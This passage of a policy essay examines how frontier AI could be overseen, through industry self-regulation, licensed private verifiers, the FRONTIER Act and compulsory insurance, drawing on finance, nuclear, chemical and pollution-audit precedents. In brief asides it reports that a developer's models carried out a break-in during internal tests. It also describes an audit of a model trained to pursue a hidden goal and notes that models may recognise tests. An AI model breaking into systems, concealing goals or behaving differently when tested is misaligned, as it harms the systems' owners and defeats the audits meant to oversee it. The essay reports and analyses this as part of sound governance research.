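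For a while the government seemed interested. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was studying a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Bessent said that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). His concern is reasonable, since a developer whose model had passed an official test could point to the result if sued.

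The three companies then decided to go ahead without government oversight, The Information reported on 24 September. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies had not settled what it could do to a member that broke the rules. By early December they had apparently neither launched it nor named a chief executive.

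The Authority could still fill gaps in the Joint Commitment. A common testing standard would let auditors judge a company against more than its own intentions, and certification could exclude auditors who are too lenient. Both depend on the founders accepting standards that sometimes cost them money.

### What FINRA has that the plan lacks

FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms. It writes rules for them, inspects them and punishes those that break the rules. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million, partly for misleading them and partly for failures that stopped them from trading. Its power comes from federal law and from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the public agency that supervises it.

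| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires it of nearly every firm that trades securities for the public | No law requires it |
| Rules | The SEC must approve most of them and can change them | The companies plan to work without government oversight |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Undecided |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then to a federal court | None announced |
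| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Not announced |
| Funding | Mainly the industry | Mainly the industry, in Hassabis's proposal |

Compulsory membership matters most. A broker that FINRA expels can no longer deal with the public, so even a large firm has to take FINRA's fines seriously. If the Standards Authority expelled OpenAI, OpenAI could keep selling its models. Its customers might mind, but a company could also leave before it was expelled and say the standards were outdated.

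The number of members also affects how freely a self-regulator can punish them. FINRA can punish almost any firm without risking much of its own income. If three founders shared the Authority's costs equally, a dispute with one of them could cost it a third of its budget.

Public supervision also protects members from FINRA. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought Alpine would probably win its argument that a private body can't put a company out of business without government review. Congress could therefore make membership of an AI authority compulsory only if it also gave a public agency some control over the authority.

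Despite its powers, FINRA has missed large frauds. A 2009 review for its board found that it had failed to act on several warnings about Allen Stanford, whose scheme cost investors about $7 billion. FINRA has an easier job than an AI body would in one respect, because its examiners can check whether customers' money is where the firm says it is. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models. It adds that an AI body would hold secrets no FINRA examination has produced, and would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

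### Nuclear plants and chemical companies

American nuclear power is probably the best case for self-regulation in a dangerous industry. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a title that refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident anywhere could close all their plants.

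INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants. These visitors know what a well-run control room looks like and can pass on methods that have worked at their own plants, the kind of local knowledge Hayek thought central authorities lacked. INPO rates each plant and shares the ratings with the heads of all the companies at a private meeting, where a bad rating is embarrassing. Ratings also affect what a plant pays for insurance.

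Safety improved a great deal. The typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by the early 1990s. The public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so the improvement was not all due to INPO.

Rees himself thought that INPO depended on the Commission. For years INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, without much effect. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's peer pressure had more effect once the Commission had shown that it would close a plant.

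AI developers share some of the nuclear companies' fear of a disaster that would hurt them all, but they compete much more directly. In the 1980s, most electricity companies had a regional monopoly and lost nothing by teaching each other how to run a reactor. If Anthropic told OpenAI everything it had learned from a failed safety test, it might also reveal how it trains its models. A few American companies also cannot represent everyone who could cause a disaster, since anyone with enough computers can run K3.

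The chemical industry had a similar shock in December 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. Member companies had to sign up, but for years nobody outside each company had to check whether it followed the codes.

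Andrew King and Michael Lenox measured the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used emissions that factories must report to the government, adjusted for how toxic each chemical is, and compared companies in the programme with other chemical companies from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. Companies that polluted more for their size and type of business were more likely to join. After joining, members did not improve faster than non-members, and some results suggested they improved more slowly. The association had not expelled anyone for breaking the codes, so a heavily polluting company could benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little to reduce its pollution.

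Later research had mixed results. In two papers published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared similar plants between 1988 and 2001. In one, plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care produced about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. In the other, membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. An explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas slow pollution mostly harms neighbours, who may never trace an illness to its source.

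If AI follows the same pattern, self-regulation will do more to prevent spectacular failures, such as a model hacking into a hospital, than to reduce scattered losses, such as pensioners losing their savings. Researchers could discover the pattern in the chemical industry only because the law made every large factory report its emissions, whether or not it had joined the programme, and AI has no comparable public record.

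Private sanctions can make a difference. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programmes in 2003 and found that companies that polluted more tended to join programmes with no real threat of expulsion. They didn't find this pattern in the forestry programme, which had expelled members for breaking its rules.

### Smaller rivals and antitrust law

An association with the power to punish careless companies can also use it against competitors. In September, Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but said the dispute was about who writes them and whose interests they protect, The Straits Times reported.

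Part of the danger comes from fixed costs. Suppose meeting a testing standard costs $20 million a year, whatever the size of the company. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion and 20% for one that takes in $100 million. Large developers could write such a standard without bad intentions. It would look reasonable to them because their own safety teams already do most of the work it requires.

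A standard might also exclude open-weight models such as K3 by requiring a company to be able to withdraw a model after an accident. If passing became a condition of deployment in the United States, Harvey might have to rebuild Tenet on a model from one of the companies that wrote the standard. The rule could still be right, because an irreversible release is riskier, but developers that keep their models on their own servers would struggle to convince anyone that they chose the rule for that reason.

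A standard can avoid some of this by exempting small developers, as Illinois does with its revenue threshold. The exemption would have to depend partly on what a model can do, since a small company may release a dangerous one.

Companies have captured standards before. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of a widely used fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the private association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, and won 394 to 390. The Supreme Court refused in 1988 to exempt the campaign from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from combining to restrain trade.

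An earlier case concerned self-regulation more directly. The New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their telephone lines to a Texas securities dealer without giving him a reason or a hearing. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled for the dealer. Federal law gave the Exchange the job of disciplining its members, but no public agency could review the Exchange's order, so antitrust law still applied.

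The Standards Authority would face the same problem if it could impose sanctions but had no public supervisor. Agreeing on how to test a model is fairly safe, because competitors often develop technical standards together. Agreeing not to buy from or sell to a developer that fails the test is riskier. The slowdown Hassabis has in mind would be riskier still, because companies that jointly delay better products can look much like a cartel that limits supply. The developers could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object, or ask Congress for an exemption, but either step would involve the government again.

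### Who should write the standards

Gadinis wants oversight to be private mainly to protect it from political interference. He says that after the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. A president could dismiss an AI regulator who blocked a friend's model or approved a rival's. He proposes an independent private board to write a standard for frontier developers, and a corps of auditors to check each company against it.

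His model is the way accounting standards are set. In 1973, professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and they ran it themselves for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise its standards unless it reformed. From 2001 the members of a new board worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. This precedent is good evidence that private standard-setters need not serve the companies that pay for them.

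The accounting precedent is a weaker argument for the plan that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have made. The accounting club became independent because a public agency withheld recognition that the club wanted. No agency has offered to recognise an AI standard on similar terms. Accounting also needed more public oversight later. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a new body under the SEC to inspect the auditors of public companies, a job the profession had previously done itself.

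Gadinis also claims that the EU's AI Act copied the systems companies had already built. This claim fits the EU's later code of practice for general-purpose models, which borrowed a good deal from developers' safety frameworks. But the Act's rules for high-risk systems are based more on older European product safety laws.

Other supporters of self-regulation care more about keeping government out. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the Joint Commitment a positive step in many ways, though Londono (2026) adds in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. Founders and investors at a technology week in San Francisco were delighted with the White House's approach, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*, but their enthusiasm is little evidence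 of whether it will protect anyone else.

On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals asked the Senate for nearly the opposite. In a letter published by ARI (2026), they called for binding safety standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits. They accepted that developers have made progress on voluntary transparency, but argued that the companies decide how far such promises go. They also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. A week later, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of frontier AI, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

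The record since 2023 supports the letter on enforcement. Developers have kept some expensive promises but rewritten others when competition made them inconvenient, and no rival has punished them for it. The record provides less evidence about who should write the technical content. A government could make a private standard compulsory, as it does in accounting, and Gadinis's worry about political control would apply more strongly to an agency that both wrote the tests and decided who had passed.

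The Council on Foreign Relations suggests using money from outside the industry to fund the definitions of "safe" and "tested", so that no AI company could influence the standard it has to meet. The companies would pay for shared testing equipment.

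## Private verifiers licensed by government

The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have no government supervisor. In a regulatory market, private bodies would also write the detailed rules and carry out inspections, but they would need a government licence and could lose it. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI when he and Gillian Hadfield first proposed regulatory markets. He is now at Anthropic, a company the scheme would regulate.

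### How a regulatory market works

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark argue that governments struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones, but that leaving the details to industry lets companies make choices about values that elected bodies ought to make. They propose that governments set the goals and licensed private verifiers work out the methods for meeting them.

1. The government sets an outcome. It can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as no unjustified discrimination in hiring.
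2. Private organisations apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. The government requires every company in the industry to buy oversight from a licensed organisation. The company chooses which one and can switch.
4. The organisation writes detailed requirements for its clients, monitors them and penalises those that break the rules.
5. The government audits the licensed organisations and can suspend or revoke the licence of any whose clients miss the outcome.

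These licensed organisations are the verifiers, or IVOs, that American bills would create.

Suppose a government decided that AI tools for lawyers may get no more than one filing deadline in 200 wrong. Harvey would have to choose a verifier for Tenet. One verifier might put test questions to Tenet every night and make Harvey withdraw any update that failed. A competing verifier might find a cheaper test that works equally well, and Harvey could switch to that verifier.

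This arrangement would remove several limits on public regulators. The government wouldn't need to know how to test or repair Tenet. A verifier could pay the salaries that AI experts command, and it could change its tests the day after an update, without rulemaking. It could also act without anyone else's agreement, unlike the standards committee that took more than four years to write ISO/IEC 42001. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* adds that a government might have to watch only five or ten verifiers instead of 1,000 companies.

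### What the government still has to find out

The threat to revoke a licence works only if the government can tell whether a verifier's clients are meeting the outcome. For Tenet, officials could do this by testing it on the deadlines in 2,000 old cases where they already knew the answers. They should find about ten mistakes if Tenet gets one in 200 wrong, but about 40 if it really gets one in 50 wrong, and the verifier would then have to explain the higher error rate.

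Catastrophes are too rare for a government to judge verifiers by their safety records. Suppose five developers use a lenient verifier, and each has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in any year. Under a strict verifier, each developer's chance would be 0.2%. After three years, the lenient verifier would have a 74% chance of a clean record, compared with 97% for the strict one. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence that a verifier is strict, and a government that waited for a disaster would discover a verifier's leniency only after the harm was done.

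For such risks, the government would have to judge a verifier's methods instead of its results, which requires much of the technical knowledge that the scheme was meant to make unnecessary. The government would still need less knowledge than a direct regulator, because it could check a sample of each verifier's work. Overseeing a few verifiers is less work than overseeing 1,000 companies, but this advantage disappears when there are only a handful of frontier developers. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* concedes that competition between verifiers is also hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a type of AI.

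A verifier can update its tests quickly, but the timing problem remains because the government has to notice when a verifier has failed to do so. Regulatory markets are therefore better suited to products such as Tenet, whose mistakes are frequent and easy to count, than to catastrophic risks.

### Rating agencies, aircraft and medical devices

Governments have relied on private inspectors before, sometimes with terrible results. Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, originally sold their ratings to investors. From the 1930s, American regulators built the ratings into their rules, for example by forbidding banks to buy low-rated bonds. In the 1970s the agencies began charging the borrowers instead. They later gave top ratings to mortgage securities that proved nearly worthless in 2008.

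*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* attributes this failure largely to weak public supervision. A 2006 law gave the Securities and Exchange Commission more power over credit rating agencies but forbade it to regulate their rating methods. Competition didn't help much either. After mistakes damaged Standard & Poor's reputation, the agency recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. By then, so many financial rules depended on ratings that no one believed the government would withdraw a large agency's approval.

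The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. Two 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019. Hadfield and Clark think an independent verifier would have had less reason to overlook the planes' faulty software. That is plausible, but the FAA was also badly understaffed. In 2014, one of its inspectors was responsible for nearly 400 people doing certification work for the agency and reviewed the work of nine. With so little supervision, an independent verifier could also do poor work without being caught.

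Medical devices are a more hopeful case. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single private audit of a manufacturer's quality management, and officials observe the auditors during some audits. The number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This growth shows that manufacturers like dealing with one auditor instead of five governments, but it doesn't show that devices became safer. Hadfield and Clark wrote in 2019 that it was too early to judge the results.

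### A voluntary version with protection from lawsuits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a government commission would license several private verifiers. Each verifier would publish its own safety and security standards and audit its clients once a year. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models.

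If a criminal used a certified developer's model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital couldn't sue the developer for carelessness. It could still sue if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection doesn't cover harm that a developer causes through its own use of a model, so OpenAI would have remained liable for the Hugging Face break-in, which its models carried out during the company's own tests.

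Ball defends the protection by comparing AI to the telephone network. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, because people use telephones for almost everything and no company could pay for all the harm that results. But a developer can often train a model to refuse to help a fraudster, which a phone company can't do with its network. Ball also argues that lawsuits are a poor way to set safety standards. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries, and only about half of the money reaches the victims.

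Developers will join a voluntary scheme only if the lawsuits it protects them from would cost more than the audits and extra precautions. If courts would rarely hold developers responsible for misuse, the protection is worth little and few will join. The scheme therefore depends on the threat of the same lawsuits that Ball considers a bad way to govern AI.

Under Ball's proposal for dealing with lenient verifiers, if the commission revokes a verifier's licence, all of its clients lose their protection, even those that did nothing wrong. A careful developer therefore has a reason to avoid a verifier with a reputation for leniency. But if most of the industry used the same verifier, revoking its licence would expose nearly every large developer to lawsuits at once. A commission might hesitate to do that, for much the same reason that the government kept tolerating the rating agencies.

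### Why rewards for catching unsafe companies can fail

A government could also pay verifiers to be strict. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a regulatory market in which paying verifiers a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails, but a less obvious form of payment works.

The model has 50 AI companies and 50 verifiers, with a government that sets the verifiers' pay. Companies race in pairs to develop a valuable new ability. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster that would destroy its gains. In the main example, skipping safety makes a company 1.5 times as fast and carries a 60% risk of disaster.

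Without effective oversight, each company in a pair gets 49 units if both are careful and 30 if both are careless. A careful company that races a careless one gets −1, because it loses the race and still pays for its safety work. Companies therefore tend to end up careless, although both would be better off if both were careful. A good verifier catches a careless company 60% of the time and slows it to half the speed of a careful one. Against a careless rival, a company then gets 39 if it is careful and about 19 if it is careless.

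Verifiers first choose whether to invest in good testing. A high-quality verifier loses 1 unit before any government payment, while a low-quality one breaks even but catches no unsafe companies. Companies see this choice and then decide whether to be always safe, always unsafe, or conditional (safe only when they face a high-quality verifier).

With a bounty, the government pays a verifier 1.2 units when it catches an unsafe company. With a "vigilant incentive", a term from Bova and colleagues, the government pays every verifier 1.2 units but takes the money back from any that missed an unsafe company. The table shows a verifier's average earnings under each system.

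| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Conditional | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails when companies are conditional, meaning they behave well only if their verifier tests well. A verifier that invests in good testing then has nobody to catch, so it never earns the bounty, however large it is. Verifiers learn to skip the investment, and companies then learn that they can be careless.

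The vigilant incentive pays for deterrence. Against conditional companies, a high-quality verifier keeps its 1.2 units and a low-quality one has to give them back. If *g* is the government's payment, *c* is the extra cost of good testing and *p* is a low-quality verifier's chance of catching an unsafe company, good testing pays when

g > c / (1 − p²).

The chance is squared because a verifier must catch both careless companies in a pair to keep its money. In the example, c is 1 and p is 0, so any payment above 1 is enough.

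Even this system doesn't keep every verifier honest. When companies are safe regardless of who is watching, a low-quality verifier earns 1.2 units and a high-quality one only 0.2 (first row). Some verifiers then stop investing, and careless companies gradually reappear.

The model also assumes that the government always finds out when a verifier has missed something. If it finds out only with probability q, a low-quality verifier keeps its payment the rest of the time, so the payment must exceed c/q. A government that discovers one missed case in ten would have to pay more than 10 units instead of 1. Bova and colleagues accept that their system needs a government that understands the latest AI and can monitor developers independently.

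Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government that regulates companies directly and is equally good at catching unsafe behaviour. The government prevented more of that behaviour, but it also slowed companies down when the risk was low enough that society would gain from speed. The market did better overall because verifiers stopped investing where they couldn't deter anyone. This is only weak evidence for private verifiers, because the model doesn't let the government regulate less when risks are low. The comparison also depends on the harm to outsiders, and Bova and colleagues find that once this is large enough, slowing companies down unnecessarily is no longer an important concern.

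Bova and colleagues expect that companies would pay more to verifiers they think will judge them favourably. The model leaves out this danger, one of the biggest in a real market, because it matches each company with a verifier, whereas in Hadfield's scheme the company chooses.

### The American bills

American legislators have proposed several versions of the scheme. The Institute for Law & AI describes most of the versions listed in the table, and Fathom has promoted the idea in several states.

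| Law or proposal | Who approves verifiers | What it means for developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Undecided | Undecided | A state commission has orders to study the idea |
| Connecticut | The consumer-protection department, which may approve up to five | Certification helps a company in court but doesn't fully protect it | Enacted in spring 2026 as a pilot lasting several years |
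| California, SB 813 | The attorney general | Certified developers would have gained protection from lawsuits over harm | Failed in 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | A new under secretary in the Commerce Department | The largest developers must hire a verifier | Before the House of Representatives |
| Anthropic's draft | Nobody, because evaluators need no licence | The government could block a model only by convincing a court of imminent catastrophic risk | Under revision since October 2026 |

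The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of these. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 with other members of both parties. In September it was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Targeted News Service reported that on 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text would follow.

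The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued for verifiers in June, when the bill was still a draft, calling them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". The bill's timetable weakens this advantage at first. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), gives the under secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first suitable verifier is licensed, developers have up to a year to hire one, and the verifier must report at least every six months. The first report could therefore arrive two years or more after the bill became law. If METR's trend continued, AI time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in that time.

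The bill requires two kinds of inspection. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and had revenue above $50 million, needs a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. If it has spent at least $10 billion and had revenue above $5 billion, it also needs a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough. The verifier can demand unredacted documents, and its review must cover the developer's internal use of its models. It sends each report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer can't edit the report first, which Anthropic could do with METR's.

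In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an article in the Washington Examiner, Fathom compares independent verification to crash-testing a product. The comparison only partly matches the bill. A crash test uses a standard car and wall and produces a measurable result. Under the bill, verifiers would judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree, and the under secretary would have no agreed measurement for resolving the disagreement.

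The rules for revoking a licence resemble the vigilant incentive. A verifier must lose its licence if models it has verified fail to reach the required level of safety, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. It must also lose its licence if technology makes its methods obsolete. These rules are sensible, but they depend on someone in the Commerce Department noticing the failures. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill creates its implementing office in a single line of its definitions.

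The July version also lets the under secretary raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to a developer that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that thinks a catastrophe is imminent would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who would decide whether to stop the model. The secretary could suspend it for up to 45 days on preliminary evidence, or for 90 days at a time on a full written finding. Violating a suspension order could cost up to $10 million a day.

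According to Capitol Releases, AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier AI, called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, though it still wanted improvements. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. The lack of a reporting channel matters especially for verifiers, because an employee may be the only person who knows that a developer has hidden something from its verifier.

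Politico published Anthropic's draft bill in October 2026, and The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not need a licence, so the government could not punish a lenient one by revoking it. A lenient evaluator would risk only its reputation, and a business can survive damage to its reputation, as the rating agencies did. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic promised to rewrite a different part of the draft, on overriding state laws, which it said was not precise enough.

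### What happened when factories chose their own auditors

The Institute for Law & AI worries about verifiers whom developers choose and pay. The best evidence for this worry comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to hire private environmental auditors, whom the factories choose and pay.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. Over two years they followed 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half to use a reformed system, and the rest continued to hire their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

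- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the factory.
- Independent engineers measured the pollution again at some of the factories soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors hired by the factories reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within a limit.

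Factories in the reformed system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period and were more honest under the reformed one, so their incentives, rather than a lack of skill or principle, explain much of the false reporting.

The trial is strong evidence that private auditors can be useful and that letting companies choose and pay them can make them nearly worthless. It can't show how much each of the reform's four parts contributed, because the factories got them all together. Pollution from a chimney is also easier to measure than the safety of a frontier model. This probably makes lenient auditing a worse problem for AI, since a verifier can more easily defend a favourable judgment when nobody can check it against a measurement.

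The FRONTIER Act requires a verifier to show that it is independent of the AI industry, and it bars developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the result of a compliance audit. But the auditor still knows that it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh.

A simple calculation shows why the threat to revoke a licence may not be enough. Suppose a verifier has n equally valuable clients, an honest report would lose it one of them, and a lenient report would lose it all of them if the government found out. If the chance of discovery is q, leniency pays when

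q < 1/n.

A verifier with 50 clients has a reason to be honest even if the government would catch only 3% of lenient reports. A verifier with two clients has that reason only if the government would catch more than half. Frontier AI has so few large developers that the number of clients per verifier would be much closer to two than to 50.

### Assigned auditors and pooled fees

Legislators could copy Gujarat's reform by having the government assign verifiers to developers and pay the verifiers from a fund that every developer contributes to, perhaps in proportion to revenue. The FRONTIER Act already makes large developers pay a fee towards a public register, so a levy for verification would extend that approach.

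Assigning verifiers, however, removes much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want. If Harvey can't choose its verifier, no verifier gains customers by inventing a cheaper test. The government could preserve some competition by giving more work to verifiers that had proved accurate. It would then have to measure their accuracy, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

A government could test its licensed verifiers every few months by asking them to find faults planted in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. Such tests would show whether a verifier can find the kinds of fault that officials thought to plant, but not whether it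 would find one nobody imagined. They also wouldn't show whether a skilled verifier goes easy on a real client.

A more direct remedy would be for a different verifier or a public agency to repeat a random sample of each verifier's work. Every repeat would let more people see a developer's secrets, which is a more serious risk when testing a frontier model than when measuring a factory's smoke. A government could limit the exposure by having its own specialists do the repeats. Those specialists could also take over the most sensitive tests, such as those for biological weapons, and leave private verifiers to examine the company's procedures.

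### Grading how much an audit can prove

Auditors can also mislead the public without lying, because they can issue a certificate after either a two-week review of selected documents or a year of full access. Some advocates of frontier AI auditing have therefore proposed four assurance levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At the highest, auditors would monitor a developer continuously and use methods that should work even if the company tried to deceive them.

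A hospital could then require a higher audit level for a model that advises on treatment than for one that writes letters. The levels would also make it harder for a developer to present a shallow audit as a thorough one. The fourth team's failure in the hidden-goal experiment suggests that access substantially affects what an auditor can find.

Assurance levels don't make a verifier independent. A lenient verifier with complete access might produce a worse report than a strict one with limited access. The highest level may also be impossible to reach for now, since verifiers have no reliable way to get accurate results from a model that recognises a test.

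### Compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) suggests compulsory liability insurance as an alternative, which would make a lenient insurer pay for its own mistakes. In a separate blog post, LawAI points out that insurers can attract customers by making an activity safer and therefore cheaper to insure. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and install devices that monitor how people drive.

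An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a better incentive to be right than a verifier that collects the same fee either way. Insurance also turns a safety judgment into a price. If a developer's premium doubled after a new release, the developer and its investors would have a reason to ask why.

But insurers face the knowledge problem too. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers can't see which models their customers use, what they use them for or whether their safety controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers mostly priced risk and did little to reduce it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for permission to limit their cover for mistakes by AI agents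 and chatbots. A compulsory scheme would have to persuade companies like these to offer cover at a price developers could afford.

Insurance also works less well as the possible harm grows. Suppose an accident would do $500 billion of damage but the developer's policy pays at most $20 billion. A precaution that lowers the yearly chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points is worth $500 million a year to society but only $20 million to the insurer. If the insurer expects the government to pay for the rest of the damage, as governments often do after disasters, it has no reason to consider losses above the policy limit. Legislators could require higher limits, but few insurers could survive paying claims that large.

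Compulsory insurance fits badly with Ball's scheme because an insurer pays only when a court would hold the developer responsible. If certification protects a developer from lawsuits over misuse, its insurer has no reason to monitor misuse. A legislature that wanted insurers to monitor developers would have to keep the lawsuits that Ball wants to remove. Even then, a victim who can't identify the model, such as a pensioner defrauded of her savings with a cloned voice, wouldn't trigger a claim.

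Another proposal would make developers share responsibility for catastrophes that any of them causes. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests they might then insure one another through a jointly owned fund, as many of the largest American law firms do, and monitor each other to protect it. Rival developers understand the technology better than any insurance company, and each would lose money if another was careless. But a law firms' fund spreads the cost of many separate mistakes across many members, whereas a single accident might bankrupt a fund with six developers. Moonshot would also have no reason to join unless American law could reach it.

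## Which concerns private bodies can carry and which need the state

Advocates of private governance argue that because regulators lack information, someone else should decide. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman examined a similar inference by asking what a regulator should do if it doesn't know what its demands will cost companies. The regulator could set a price and let each company choose how much to do, or it could order a fixed amount.

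### Why ignorance doesn't settle who decides

A government that wants AI companies to test their models more could pay a set price for each unit of testing or order a fixed number of units. With perfect information, it could get the same result either way. Weitzman studied regulators who lack perfect information. He cited Hayek and accepted that even the engineers closest to production have to find the cheapest method by trial and error, so a distant authority knows still less about costs.

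In Weitzman's approximation, the advantage of the price over the fixed amount is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²).

- Δ is society's expected gain from setting a price instead of ordering a fixed amount. A positive number favours the price and a negative one favours the fixed amount.
- σ² measures the regulator's ignorance. It is the average squared error in its estimate of marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of testing.
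- C″ is how fast marginal cost rises as a company does more testing.
- B″ is how fast the benefit of one more unit changes. It is negative because each extra unit usually does less good than the last. A large negative number means that harm rises steeply when companies test too little.

Suppose σ² is 4, meaning the regulator is typically wrong by 2 about marginal cost, and C″ is 2. If B″ is −1, then Δ = 4 × 1/8 = 0.5, and the regulator should set a price and leave the choice to companies. If B″ is −6, then Δ = 4 × (−4)/8 = −2, and the regulator should fix a limit.

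These numbers can be worked out from one company's decision. Suppose testing costs 2 more per unit than the regulator expected. A company that receives a fixed price per unit will do one unit less, which saves it an average of 1 more than the price. When B″ is −1, the public loses an average of 0.5 more than the price, so society gains 0.5 when the company cuts back. When B″ is −6, the public loses an average of 3 more than the price, so society loses 2.

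The regulator's ignorance affects the size of Δ but not its sign. If σ² doubled to 8, the two results would be 1 and −4. Proving that a regulator knows very little about costs therefore proves only that choosing the wrong instrument would cause a large loss. Which instrument is wrong depends on how steeply harm rises.

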